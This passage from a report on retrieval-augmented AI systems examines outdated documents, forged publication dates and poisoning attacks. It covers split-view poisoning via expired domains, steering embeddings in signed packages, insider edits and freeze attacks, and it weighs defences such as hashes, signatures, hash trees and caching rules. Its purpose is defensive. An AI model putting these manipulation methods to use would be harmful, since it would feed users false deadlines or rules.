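The better order for the passages also depended on the model. Llama 3.1 70B answered 90% of questions correctly with the newer passage first and 75% with the older one first. Qwen 2.5 7B answered 42% correctly with the newer passage first and 70% with the older one first, so putting the newest text first may raise one model's accuracy and sharply lower another's.

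Ouyang and colleagues also tried to keep outdated documents out of the prompt by ranking older documents lower. The share of questions with an outdated document in the top five results fell from 88% to 50%. But the share with the current document in the top five also fell, from 87% to 70%, presumably because many correct documents are old. The old and new documents in this test were versions of the same article, so they were nearly identical. Outdated material on the open web is more varied, and the method might work better or worse there.

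### Newer models, and what a date can tell them

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested newer models on 317 real reversals in medicine, law, software and platform rules. One is the advice to give beta-blockers routinely after certain heart attacks, which was once standard. They counted only questions that a model answered correctly without documents, and measured how often one outdated recommendation made it wrong:

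P = (answers that became wrong) / (answers that were right without documents)

P was 74 out of 83 (89%) on the medical questions for an April 2026 version of GPT-5.5, so knowing the right answer gave the model little protection.

That figure may overstate the effect of ordinary staleness, however, because the paper's main text doesn't specify whether the GPT-5.5 prompt included an instruction to follow the document over the model's own knowledge. On two small models, this instruction roughly doubled the damage, from 30% to 66% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 37% to 75% for Qwen 2.5 7B. The standard prompt also falsely labeled the outdated text as the "most current" documentation. The 30% and 37% come from prompts with a neutral heading and no such instruction, so they are better estimates of the effect of ordinary staleness, though only for small models.

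Making models less likely to follow retrieved documents would not be a good remedy. When Ahmed and colleagues supplied the up-to-date medical document instead, six open models corrected 97% to 100% of the answers they had got wrong without it. Developers want models to accept new information, but it is difficult to limit this to documents that still apply.

To see whether dates are enough for this, the researchers took 50 outdated recommendations and showed each one twice, with everything identical except the date of the question. On one date the recommendation was still valid and on the other it had lapsed. They then computed

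G = R(valid) − R(lapsed)

where R is the share of answers that follow the old recommendation. A model that always follows it, or never does, scores 0. A model that follows it only while it is valid scores 1.

| Model | Dates only | Expiry date in a sentence | Expiry date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
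| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Dates alone made almost no difference, but the two large models used an explicit expiry date almost perfectly. Poor reasoning only partly explains the low scores in the first column. A 2019 date on a document doesn't show that its advice lapsed in 2023, and a model that has no information about the change can't work it out. For the heating grant, "valid for claims until 31 March 2026" would be far more useful than "published in October 2025".

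Murshed's results seem to show the opposite. In one of his tests, the search always or almost always ranked the current fact first, with older versions below it, yet Qwen 2.5 14B answered only 32.7% of questions correctly. When Murshed added the year to each statement, Qwen's accuracy rose to 98.3%, and that of a second model, GLM-4.6, rose from 68.4% to 95.7%.

The results probably differ because the models had different tasks. Murshed's prompts contained both versions, so the model only had to pick the later year. Ahmed and colleagues gave the model a single old document and nothing to compare it with. The Wikipedia benchmark supplied both versions with dates and still recorded large losses, but its dates were often just a month apart and its passages were longer than Murshed's single sentences. Dates seem to help most when the search finds every version, the dates are correct and clearly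 different, and the newest version is the one that applies.

The newest version of a rule doesn't always apply. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) describes a small test on building regulations, run eighteen days before a set of amendments took effect. On each of two indexes that held the amendments, the system presented a future rule as current in one of five answers. It had retrieved the right document, but its answer omitted that the rule was not yet in force. Five questions are too few to estimate an error rate, but a preference for new documents would make this error worse.

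### Vague, missing and automatic dates

A web page can have several dates: when someone wrote it, when someone last edited it, when the system copied it, and when its contents began and ceased to apply. The resident needs to know when the contents apply, but software usually records the other dates. AWS advises developers to track ingestion timestamps, which can help them find copies that nobody has refreshed, but not pages that were already out of date when the system copied them. Mem0, another memory program that Murshed tested, doesn't return validity dates with its records.

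Even a "last updated" date can be misleading. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* that most updates to web pages are minor, and that correcting a typing error can reset the date without changing the substance. Such a correction may make last year's grant page look new.

The text itself may express time too loosely to help. Chen, Chen and Chen (2026), in *DeFuzzRAG*, took 1,000 Wikipedia passages about historical events and had GPT-4o replace the exact dates with vaguer wording of four kinds:

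| Kind of vagueness | Exact wording | Vague wording |
|---|---|---|
| Broad or seasonal date | 28 July 1914 | summer of 1914 |
| Unclear period | from 1990 to 1995 | in the following years |
| Event described indirectly | October Revolution | later that year the Bolsheviks seized power |
| Rough position in time | in 1911 | in the early 20th century |

For questions with exact dates, an embedding search using the model MPNet placed at least one passage from the right period in its top five results 79% of the time. Vague wording lowered that to 67%, and lowered the rate for a keyword search from 56% to 46%.

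Their remedy, DeFuzzRAG, adds three steps after the search. A small language model turns the question into a range of years, estimates a range for each retrieved passage, and discards passages whose range doesn't overlap with the question's. When Llama 2 7B made the estimates, the hit rate on vague passages rose from 67% to 78%, and the time per question rose from 0.7 to 2.3 seconds.

The overlap rule is lenient, however. For a question about the Cold War before 1975, it kept a passage comparing Cold War alliances with those of Napoleon's time, because the model had given that passage a range of 1799 to 1991. The method also estimates which period a passage describes, but a statement about the present can describe the right period and still be wrong. And no model can tell which winter the heading "claims for this winter" means without knowing when the agency wrote it.

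Better embeddings alone would not solve this. Chen and colleagues prove that similarity scores cannot put times in order if the score is symmetric, meaning that s(u, v) = s(v, u), as cosine similarity is. Let φ(t) be the embedding of a time t, and let D be any rule H that uses only the similarity of two times to decide which came first:

D(t₁, t₂) = H( s(φ(t₁), φ(t₂)) ) = H( s(φ(t₂), φ(t₁)) ) = D(t₂, t₁)

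A rule based only on a symmetric similarity score gives the same answer for (t₁, t₂) as for (t₂, t₁). But if t₁ came first, a correct rule must return "earlier" for the first pair and "later" for the second. Combining several embedding models doesn't help, because their scores are all symmetric too. The proof doesn't apply to software that reads the dates themselves, which is why DeFuzzRAG extracts them as a separate step.

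### Recent-looking text and forged dates

If a system ranks recent pages higher, an attacker can raise a page's rank by giving it a newer date. Fang and colleagues tested whether language models that rerank search results rank passages higher when they have newer dates. They had seven models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, rank 100 passages for each of 129 queries. They then put an invented publication date in front of every passage and had the models rank them again. The passage in last place got 1 January 2025, the one above it got a date a year earlier, and so on back to 1926 for the passage in first place.

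After the second ranking, the average date of the top ten was 0.8 to 4.8 years later, depending on the model and the set of queries. One passage moved 95 places. Fang and colleagues conclude that every model favours newer text, but the design probably exaggerates the effect. The top ten passages started with the ten oldest dates, so replacing any of them, even at random, would have made the average date later. The study describes no control run with the same date on every passage.

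A second experiment used pairs of passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. Four open models chose the better passage in each pair. The researchers then dated the chosen passage 1980 and the other 2025, and asked again. On average, the choice reversed in 25% of pairs for Llama 3 8B, the most susceptible model, and 9% for Qwen 2.5 72B, the least. The researchers never swapped the dates, so some reversals may have come from adding any date at all. That could explain much of the 9%, but it is hard to explain a rate of 25% that way. Larger models were generally more resistant, and all of the models date from 2024 or earlier.

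Labeling a document as current can also affect the model that writes the answer. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests, changing an outdated document's heading from a neutral one to "most current" raised the share of overturned answers from 36% to 60% for Qwen 2.5 7B. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose only from 30% to 34%, which could be due to chance.

Preferring recent documents still helps somewhat when their dates are accurate. Ahmed and colleagues built a reranker that combined relevance with recency, and it lowered the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. The benefit was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could move outdated documents up the list. A forged grant notice given yesterday's date gains the same advantage over an agency page last edited in October.

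### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, killing more than 150 people, about 120 of them children. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* summarises a Bloomberg investigation that cited more than two dozen current and former US officials. By their account, the main targeting database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, although walls had separated the school from the military compound by about 2017. In 2019 an analyst noted changes at the site in a separate system, but the main database kept the old classification.

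The source record itself was therefore outdated, so fetching it again would have returned the same classification. The information that could have corrected it was in another system, which had no connection to the targeting database, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*.

Officials and Palantir disagree about AI's role in the strike. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* cites officials who said some military staff relied too heavily on Palantir's Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled platform that helps select targets, and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data fed into Maven or for spotting flaws in it, and that nothing showed its software had caused the strike. Both accounts could be accurate, because software can work as designed while its users count on a check that it doesn't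 perform.

The officials also blamed cuts to the teams that work to prevent civilian harm and the pace of the campaign, which struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. No member of those teams reviewed the site beforehand, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. These press accounts all draw on the Bloomberg investigation, so they do not independently confirm it. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by late November 2026.

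## What do integrity checks prove about a record?

An integrity check compares a record with a value created from it earlier, such as a hash or a digital signature. A match shows that the record hasn't changed since then. The database entry for the school in Minab would have passed such a check because nobody had tampered with it. How far a match justifies relying on a record depends on who created the value and when.

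The table lists four such checks, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Check | What someone stores | What the software compares | Who has to be honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash from the first download | A hash of each page | Today's hash with the stored one | Whoever controlled the page that day, and whoever keeps the hashes |
| Publisher's signature | A signature with each page, and the publisher's public key | The signature with the page and the key | Everyone who can use the publisher's secret key |
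| Hash tree | One hash for the whole corpus | That hash with one recomputed from a passage and its proof | Whoever assembled the corpus and published the hash |
| Provenance log | A signed list of every change | The record with its logged history | Everyone who signs entries, and the log's operator unless outsiders keep copies |

### A hash from the first download

The cheapest check needs no help from the publisher. When the system first downloads a page x, it stores the hash h = H(x). Later it reads its copy or downloads the page again, gets some content x′, and accepts it only if

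H(x′) = h

The hash function H is usually SHA-256, which is designed to make it infeasible to find two different files with the same hash. The check detects edits made to the stored copy after the first download, but not a forgery that was already on the page at that time.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) proposed this check for training data in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, after finding a cheap way to poison such data. They examined image collections whose maintainers could not publish the images because of storage costs, privacy or copyright. The maintainers instead published lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloaded the images. Users could therefore receive different images from the ones the maintainers had seen, so the researchers called the attack split-view poisoning.

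When a domain name's owner lets it expire, an attacker can buy it and decide what people download from its addresses, without breaking into anything. At 2023 prices, control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images, cost at most $60 a year. On the day COYO-700M came out, anyone with $1,000 could already have bought expired domains hosting 0.1% of its images, because some domains had lapsed during the nearly one year its makers spent gathering the addresses.

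To find out whether people still used the older lists, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset, logged the requests, and returned error messages instead of images. They counted over 800 downloads that they could have poisoned and found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack before them.

The researchers' remedy was to publish the SHA-256 hash of each image beside its address, so that download software can discard any image that doesn't match. Four LAION datasets and the two Conceptual Captions datasets, CC3M and CC12M, adopted it. The researchers also added the check as an option in img2dataset, which made about three-quarters of the requests they had logged. Published hashes protect nobody unless software checks them. Two older collections of faces already had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each collection, only one checked them.

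### Harmless changes and small forgeries

A strict hash check also rejects a lot of good data. Carlini and colleagues had the original 2018 files of CC3M and downloaded the same addresses again in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their hash. A downloader that enforced the check would have thrown away 62% of the images it could still get.

A failed hash check is good evidence that an image has changed, but weak evidence of an attack. Probably almost none of those 1.8 million changes were attacks, since websites routinely resize images, crop them or save them in a new format. When the researchers searched CC3M for domains where both the owner and the images had changed, they found one, which belonged to a speculator who served advertisements.

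One response is a perceptual hash, which stays the same when an image changes only slightly. COYO-700M came with these hashes. But a hash that tolerates changes must be the same for many different images, so an attacker can adjust a harmful image until its hash matches the original's. Carlini and colleagues cite several published attacks that do this and conclude that perceptual hashes would not meaningfully prevent split-view poisoning.

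Tolerating small changes is an even worse idea for text, because a harmful edit can be tiny. In *RAGShield*, Patil (2026) changed a single number in each of 20 passages. The embeddings of the original and altered passages had an average similarity of 0.9964, where 1 means identical. A check that accepted everything above 0.99 would have passed a typical forgery of this kind, but might well have rejected an honest rewrite of the same passage in plainer language.

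Web pages that change every day are the hardest case. If the system hashes the whole page, a new advertisement or today's date in the header breaks the match, but it can hash only the main text. Patil's design also strips invisible characters and hidden text before hashing, and it blocks a document if more than 20% of its content was hidden. This filtering removes some false alarms. But if the agency moves its deadline from 31 March to 15 March, the main text changes and the check fails, just as it would for a forgery.

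Carlini and colleagues likewise note that web crawls in general have no trusted original to compare with, and no limit on how much a legitimate update may change a page. An operator can use a mismatch to decide which pages to look at again, but not to determine which version is right. Hashes from the first download therefore work much better for records that should never change, such as a dated notice or a regulation as enacted, than for pages of current information.

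### A publisher's signature

If the publisher signs each version of a page, honest updates can pass. The agency computes a hash h of the page and signs it with its secret key, together with its own name s and the time t:

σ = Sign(secret key, h ‖ s ‖ t)

The symbol ‖ means that the items are joined end to end. Anyone with the agency's public key can check that σ matches the page. When the deadline changes, the agency signs the new text, and the system accepts the new version without having seen it before.

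The system now depends on everyone who can use the agency's key, and on having the right public key. Few publishers offer signatures. Patil notes that the US Government Publishing Office signs documents in the *Federal Register*, but most government documents have no such arrangement.

A secure web connection is no substitute for an integrity check. It shows that the system reached a server controlled by the domain's current owner, who may have bought the domain after a previous owner let it expire. Carlini and colleagues obtained valid security certificates for all of the domains they bought.

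A signature also covers only the bytes the publisher signed, whether or not they are consistent with each other. The small offline devices in *Signed but Steerable* receive packages of text with precomputed embeddings. A valid signature shows who made the package, but not that the embeddings were computed from the text. A dishonest publisher could send a harmless note with an embedding that makes the system retrieve it for unrelated questions.

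The device can recompute each embedding and compare. It won't get exactly the same numbers, because different processors round differently, so it has to allow some tolerance. Let m(q) be the difference between two angles: the angle from question q to the best passage, and the angle from q to the runner-up. If the device accepts any embedding whose cosine similarity to its own is at least τ, an attacker can turn the runner-up's embedding towards the question and make it rank first whenever

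m(q) < arccos τ

These margins are small, often only a few degrees. A tolerance of τ = 0.999, or 2.6°, left 25% of questions exposed with one embedding model and 17% with another. With a tolerance of about 25°, wide enough to allow for low-precision arithmetic, the attacker could change the top result for at least 98% of questions.

Those percentages count every question for which some passage could displace the right one, including cases where the replacement is nearly a duplicate and does no harm. A test on a Raspberry Pi gives a better idea of the damage. The researchers added a note stating that the requested information was not in the collection, with an embedding chosen to place it among the top three passages. Correct answers fell from 75 to 39 out of 100 under the 25° tolerance. Under the 2.6° tolerance, the note almost never got through, and 74 answers were correct.

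They solve this by comparing the compressed codes that vector databases store in place of full embeddings, since small rounding differences rarely change a code. When a value is so close to a boundary that either of two codes would be valid, the device keeps its own. In effect, the device uses embeddings it computed itself. This removes the publisher's influence, but checking eight passages a second slowed the language model on the same Raspberry Pi by 23% to 31%.

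### A hash tree over the whole corpus

A hash tree, or Merkle tree, combines the hashes of all documents into a single hash, called the root. An operator can publish the root in advance and later prove that a given passage belongs to the corpus without sending the rest of the corpus.

The method is easy to follow with a toy hash function. To combine two hashes a and b, take the last two digits of 3a + 7b. Suppose that the agency's corpus has four documents with these hashes:

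| Document | Hash |
|---|---|
| 1. This year's grant page (15 March) | 42 |
| 2. Last year's grant page (31 March) | 17 |
| 3. Opening hours | 63 |
| 4. Privacy notice | 29 |

The operator combines them in pairs, and then combines the results:

Documents 1 and 2: 3 × 42 + 7 × 17 = 245, which gives 45

Documents 3 and 4: 3 × 63 + 7 × 29 = 392, which gives 92

Root: 3 × 45 + 7 × 92 = 779, which gives 79

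The operator publishes the root, 79. When a resident's software receives document 1, it also receives a proof made up of two numbers, 17 and 92. The software hashes the document and gets 42, combines 42 with 17 to get 45, and combines 45 with 92 to get 79. This matches the published root, so the document belongs to the corpus.

Suppose someone changes the date to 15 May and the forged page has the hash 58. Combining 58 with 17 gives 93, and combining 93 with 92 gives 23 instead of 79, so the forgery fails. With only 100 possible hashes, a forger could soon find wording that produces 79, but SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible values.

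The proof stays short as the corpus grows, because each extra level of the tree doubles the number of documents but adds only one hash to the proof. For a million documents, the proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. *VCT* (2026), a paper on verifiable records of chatbot conversations, contrasts this with a simple chain of hashes, where the proof grows in proportion to the number of entries.

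However, a proof that one passage belongs to the corpus doesn't show that the search left nothing out. The operator could answer the resident's question with document 2, last year's page, and supply the numbers 42 and 92 as proof. Her software would hash the page to get 17, combine 42 with 17 to get 45, and combine that with 92 to get 79 again. The check would pass, and she would read that the deadline is 31 March. The hash of the page she needed, 42, is part of the proof, but she can't tell from that number what the page says.

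To rule this out, the operator has to prove that it ran the search correctly. *V3DB* (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for doing this. The operator publishes a hash-tree commitment to each snapshot of the corpus. If a customer disputes a result, the operator produces a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify a computation without seeing the private data behind it. The proof shows that the listed results are exactly what the agreed search procedure returns on that snapshot. It would expose an operator that skipped steps to save money, favoured a sponsor or searched a snapshot other than the one it named.

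Such proofs have become fairly fast and small. *Atlas* (Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues, 2026) presents one for HNSW, the search method that large systems use most often. A proof took 0.8 seconds for an index of a million embeddings and 2.0 seconds for 100 million. For the million-embedding index, the proof was 16.5 kilobytes, and the customer's software checked it in 40 milliseconds. That may be too slow for every search on a busy service, but it is easily fast enough for spot checks and disputes.

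A correct search can still miss the right page. HNSW takes shortcuts, and Avramov and colleagues' target for practical use was to find the nearest item for at least 90% of questions. Their proof also applies to the index as the operator built it. If the operator left out this year's grant page or gave it a misleading embedding, the search will be correct but the page still won't appear. Both systems also take the published commitment as given. Qiu and colleagues leave it to others to establish which snapshot is current, for example through signed announcements or a public log.

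### A provenance log

A provenance log records who changed what and when. Each entry carries a signature and usually the hash of the entry before it, so altering an old entry breaks every later link. For the grant page, the log might show that on 3 October an editor changed the date from 31 March to 15 March, and that the system downloaded the new version two days later. If the new date turns out to be wrong, the operator can trace where it came from and find other records from the same person.

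Similar schemes already exist, such as sigstore, which attaches signatures to published software, and C2PA, which links photographs, video and audio to the device that made them and to their editing history. *VectorSmuggle* (2026) describes both and extends the idea to embeddings. As *Signed but Steerable* points out, signing an embedding reveals later changes to it but does not help if the signer chose a misleading embedding.

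An operator with full control of a log could rewrite it from the beginning or show different versions to different customers. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes this argument about logs of AI agents' actions and proposes recording hashes of the log with outside timestamping services or on a blockchain, so that a rewritten log would no longer match the hashes. Carlini and colleagues recommend something similar for datasets, modelled on the public logs in which companies record websites' security certificates. If everyone can see the same log, a maintainer can't quietly give one user a different dataset.

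### Old data with a valid signature

The signature on an old version of a record remains valid after the publisher updates the record. For example, an attacker who controls the connection to an agency's site, or a copy of the site, can mislead a system by serving last year's grant page. The attacker doesn't need to forge anything, because the page has the agency's genuine signature.

An attacker can pass off an outdated version as current in two ways. In a rollback attack, the attacker supplies a version older than one the system has already seen. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps supplying the version the system already has, so the system never learns of a newer one. Both terms come from software updates, where an attacker may want a computer to keep a version with a known security hole. The Update Framework, a specification that developers began in 2009 after finding security flaws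 in all the popular Linux package managers, has a separate defence against each attack.

The publisher signs lists of its files and their hashes, and every list has a version number and an expiry date. When a system receives a new list, it checks that enough of the right keys have signed it, and then applies two more tests:

version of the new list ≥ version of the list already held

expiry date of the new list > time at which the update began

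Suppose list 7 contains last year's grant page and list 8 contains this year's. If a system already has list 8 and an attacker sends list 7, the version test fails and the system reports a possible rollback. But if the system still has list 7 and the attacker keeps sending it, the version test passes. This is a freeze, which the system can detect once list 7 passes its expiry date, because it should have received a newer list by then.

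Short expiry dates would normally be a burden because they require frequent signing, and the most important keys should stay offline to make them harder to steal. The Update Framework uses a separate key for this. At short intervals, an automated process signs a small file with it to confirm which set of lists is the latest. That key has to stay online, so it is easier to steal, but a thief who had only that key couldn't make a system accept a forged page. At worst, the thief could prolong a freeze until the other lists expired.

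The same lists also prevent what The Update Framework's *Security* page calls a mix-and-match attack, in which an attacker combines files that were never current together. In a retrieval system, that could mean pairing new text with old embeddings, or this year's regulation with last year's guidance on it. *Signed but Steerable* borrows several of these ideas for its update packages. In its tests, the device rejected all 12 attacks on the structure of an update.

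Even with these defences, an attacker can keep a system on the current list until it expires, so an expiry period of a week allows a freeze of up to a week. A newly installed system has no earlier version to compare with, and a system with a wrong clock can misjudge whether the list has expired. The specification also cannot force an update through. It ensures that the system detects the problem, but the operator decides whether the system should refuse to answer or warn the user.

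The expiry date also applies to the list, not to the facts in it. If the agency forgets to update its grant page, the automated process will correctly confirm every day that last year's page is the latest version. Most websites don't publish such lists, so a system that reads the open web can't apply either test to them.

### A proposal for government documents

Patil's proposal, from April 2026, combines several of these checks for AI systems that answer citizens' questions about taxes and benefits. Each document carries a hash, a source, a time, a signature and a trust score. The *Federal Register* and the US Code get a score of 1.0, agency publications 0.8, public comments 0.3 and unsigned documents 0.1. The system then ranks documents by

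score = similarity × trust^α

where α determines how much trust matters. With α = 1, an agency page with a similarity of 0.80 scores 0.64, while a public comment with a similarity of 0.95 scores only 0.29. Last year's page and this year's come from the same agency, however, so the trust score does nothing to separate them.

A signature can't stop someone who has a valid key, so Patil added checks that compare the content of new documents with the existing corpus. The test used 500 Wikipedia passages, 63 attack documents and 200 questions. The figures below are attack success rates.

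| Attacker | No defence | Signature layer only | Content checks only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with unsigned documents | 13.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Forger with invalid signatures | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Someone hiding text in a document | 8.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Insider with a valid key | 8.0% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Insider who knows the defences | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0% | 0% |

The third column shows that the signature layer stopped every outsider but no insiders. The content checks alone matched the perfect result in the last column, so the test doesn't measure what signatures add to them.

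Patil's test was probably also too easy. Around nine in ten attacks failed even without a defence, whereas Zou and colleagues' planted texts succeeded about 90% of the time. Patil varied the settings of the content checks widely, got a 0% attack success rate every time, and takes this as a sign that the defence is robust, but it could equally mean that the attack documents were easy to tell apart from the rest. One of the checks flags a new document that is similar to an authoritative one but not identical, which would describe this year's grant page as well as a forgery. The test material included no genuine changes of policy, so the reported zero false alarms don't show how the system would treat them.

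Patil also designed an attack to defeat the system. An insider changed one number in each of 20 existing passages, such as 1788 to 1789. The content checks examined only new documents, so they never ran, and the attack succeeded on 17.5% of questions. The suggested remedy is to store a hash of every document and require a new signature for any change. That would catch someone who can edit the corpus but can't sign changes, though an insider who can do both could still sign the altered passage.

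The proposal includes a formula for how much partial signing helps. If a share p of the documents have valid signatures, Patil argues, then an outsider's success rate is at most

ASR ≤ (1 − p) × ASR without the defence

This is right when p = 1, because the system then admits no unsigned documents, but it seems too optimistic for smaller values. If the system still accepts some unsigned documents, an attacker can aim all of theirs at one question, and a few can be enough however large the corpus is. Signing 90% of a corpus would not reduce that attack by 90%, although ranking unsigned documents lower would make it harder.

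The work is best read as a design with a first trial. The prototype imitated digital signatures by using one secret key to both make and check each mark, so it didn't test how agencies would distribute and protect real keys. Patil also wrote simplified versions of the two rival defences for comparison. The effect on a language model's answers was judged from ten worked scenarios instead of a running system.

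### What the security agencies recommend

Official advice covers most of the same checks. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the agency wrote with five others from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, deals with data for both training and operating AI systems. The agencies recommend that organisations

- obtain data from authoritative sources where possible, and record its path through the system in a signed, append-only database;
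- use hashes to detect changes in storage and in transit;
- sign the original data, and have each person who revises it sign the revision, using signature methods that a quantum computer could not break.

They also adopt the remedy for split-view poisoning, and add that whoever compiles a list of web addresses should periodically download the data again. If the data has changed, that person should confirm that the new version is sound, or else remove the item or flag it for review.

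Part of this advice is harder to apply to a retrieval system than to a training set. A training set can stay fixed for months, so a strict hash check adds little work once the data is in place, but a retrieval system exists largely to provide information that changes. The agencies acknowledge a related difficulty with append-only databases: organisations may need to delete old material. A retrieval system has to do this constantly, or at least keep outdated entries out of its search results while preserving them in the log.

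The agencies agree with Carlini and colleagues that data crawled from the open web has no trusted original to hash. They suggest accepting an item only if it appears on many different websites, and they advise organisations that can't examine the data properly not to use web-crawled datasets until there are better ways to establish trust. The many-websites requirement would make false data harder to plant, but it could also exclude a correct record, such as a small agency's grant deadline, that may appear on only one page.

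Content credentials are signed labels that record where a file came from and how people have edited it. A reader cannot tell from these labels alone whether the content is true.

### When the agency signs the wrong date

Even if the agency adopts all of these measures, a page on which a clerk has typed 25 March instead of 15 March can pass every check. The agency signs the page. The system downloads it, checks the signature and stores a hash, which matches every time the system reads its copy. The hash tree includes the page, and a proof of the search shows that it is the best result for the resident's question. The list that contains the page has the highest version number and doesn't expire until tomorrow. The log shows an unbroken history back to an authorised member of staff.

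Every check works as intended and passes. The checks would also pass if the clerk had taken a bribe or a thief had used the clerk's key. In an earlier study of their own update packages, the *Signed but Steerable* researchers found that a package with poisoned content and a valid signature passed every check they had built into the format.

Once somebody noticed the mistake, the agency could use the log to see who had entered the date and when, but by then the resident may already have lost her grant.

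## How long should a cached record be trusted?

An integrity check can show that nobody has altered a copy of the grant page, but the agency may have changed the page since the system made that copy. A retrieval system therefore also needs a limit on how long it uses each copy, called the time to live (TTL). If the TTL is too short, the system wastes time and money fetching pages that haven't changed, but if it is too long, residents may get last year's deadline.

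### The web's own rules

Browsers and other web software already follow a common set of rules for this. Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, in *HTTP Caching*, the current standard, define a stored page as fresh as long as

freshness lifetime > current age

The publisher can set a page's lifetime in an HTTP header sent with it. For example, max-age=3600 lets a cache reuse the page for an hour. After that, the copy is "stale" under the HTTP standard, whether or not the page has changed. "Expired" is a clearer word, because the copy may still be correct. A copy may also become wrong before its lifetime ends.

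A page's age counts from when the publisher's own server generated it or last confirmed it. If a page spends 40 minutes in one cache and then 30 minutes in another, it is 70 minutes old and past a one-hour limit. Microsoft's 60-second limit on saved answers does not account for the age of the pages they are based on. To follow the web's rule, an answer would have to expire as soon as any of its source pages did.

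Many publishers set no lifetime, in which case the cache may estimate one. Fielding and colleagues suggest basing the estimate on how long the page has gone without an edit, with 10% of that time as a typical setting. This is sensible for most pages but works badly for one that changes once a year, because the estimate is longest just before the change. Suppose the agency last edited its grant page on 3 October, and a system copies the page on 20 September of the following year. The page has gone 352 days without an edit, so the copy gets a lifetime of 35 days and expires on 25 October. If the agency posts the new deadline on 3 October, the system can keep using the old one for three weeks.

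When a copy expires, the cache can revalidate it instead of downloading the whole page again. The cache sends the server either the date of the last modification or the ETag, a short label that identifies one version of a page. If the page hasn't changed, the server replies with the code 304, "Not Modified", and the copy's age restarts from zero. Otherwise the server sends the new version. A publisher can also require this check before every use with the no-cache setting, which, despite its name, still allows the page to be stored.

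Software can ignore these rules. Google's documentation says its crawlers support only two caching signals, ETags and modification dates, so an agency that sets a one-hour lifetime can't rely on Google's crawler to return within the hour. Revalidation also rarely lets Google skip a download. Google's *Crawling December* (2024) reports that a local cache could have served 0.017% of the company's fetches, or about one in 6,000, down from 0.026% ten years earlier.

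Developers who use a ready-made tool may not be able to choose a TTL. Anthropic manages the cache of its web fetch tool automatically and warns that its behaviour may change. Later versions of the tool have a setting, use_cache, that lets developers bypass the cache. This is probably worth the extra delay for a question about a deadline or a price.

### When the source is unreachable

Sometimes a copy has expired and the publisher's server doesn't respond. The system can then use the expired copy or do without it.

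The web standard lets a cache serve an expired copy only if it can't reach the source, or if the publisher or the user's software has agreed to it. A publisher can forbid this with the setting must-revalidate, which requires the cache to return an error instead. Fielding and colleagues say this setting should be used only where an unchecked copy could cause real trouble, such as a payment that silently fails.

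Publishers can also let caches use expired copies for a limited time. *HTTP Cache-Control Extensions for Stale Content* (Nottingham, 2010) gives the example of a page with a lifetime of 600 seconds and a stale-if-error setting of 1,200 seconds. For the first 10 minutes, a cache can use its copy freely. For the next 20 minutes, it can use the copy only if an attempt to check it has failed. After 30 minutes, if the check fails, the cache has to pass on the error.

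A related setting, stale-while-revalidate, lets the cache return an expired copy immediately and check it in the background. This suits a busy news site, where only a few readers get the old version before the new one arrives. It works much less well for rarely asked questions, because the only person to ask in a given week may get the old copy. Nottingham advises publishers to add the time before a copy expires to the time the cache may still serve it afterwards, and consider whether they could accept a copy that old.

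The domain name system, which translates website names into network addresses, is more permissive. In *Serving Stale Data to Improve DNS Resiliency*, Lawrence, Kumari and Sood argue that an expired address is better than none. They suggest keeping expired addresses for one to three days and using them only after a recent attempt to refresh them has failed. Akamai, a company that delivers web content, has used expired addresses this way since 2011, and Lawrence and colleagues credit the practice with preventing major incidents.

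This reasoning holds less well for an AI assistant. Network addresses seldom change during an outage, and a wrong one often fails at once, so the user notices the error, but an old grant deadline looks exactly like a current one. The engineers who discussed the proposal for the domain name system considered marking expired addresses but rejected the idea as too much work for too little benefit. Such a marker would be much more useful in an AI answer because a person will read it.

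Lawrence and colleagues also mention that an attacker could knock a source offline to keep old data in use for longer. They add that anyone able to do this could probably do worse. For AI answers, though, keeping old data in use might be the attacker's goal. The attack resembles the freeze attack that signed expiry dates are meant to expose.

When an agent's search fails, AWS recommends that the agent continue from the model's own knowledge and tell the user that the information may not be current. For prices, stock levels and system status, it advises developers to query the authoritative source instead of a cache. If the agency's server is down, the resident cannot get her deadline through either measure.

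Ouyang and colleagues found that an outdated passage can do more harm than no passage, which is some reason to withhold an expired copy. But every outdated passage in that test was known to be wrong, whereas an expired copy may well be right. A reasonable compromise is to give the deadline with the date of the last successful check and a statement that the page is currently unreachable. The software should add this notice itself, because models often make poor use of bare dates.

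### How often a copy will be wrong

How risky an expired copy is depends on how often the page changes. The usual model assumes that a page is equally likely to change in any hour, however long ago it last changed. Its half-life, h, is then the time after which there is a 50% chance that it has changed. After two half-lives the chance that it is still the same is a quarter, and after three it is an eighth. The chance that the page has changed by the time a copy reaches age t is

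P(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/h)

The same formula can be written with the change rate λ, the average number of changes per hour:

P(t) = 1 − e^(−λt), where λ = ln 2 / h

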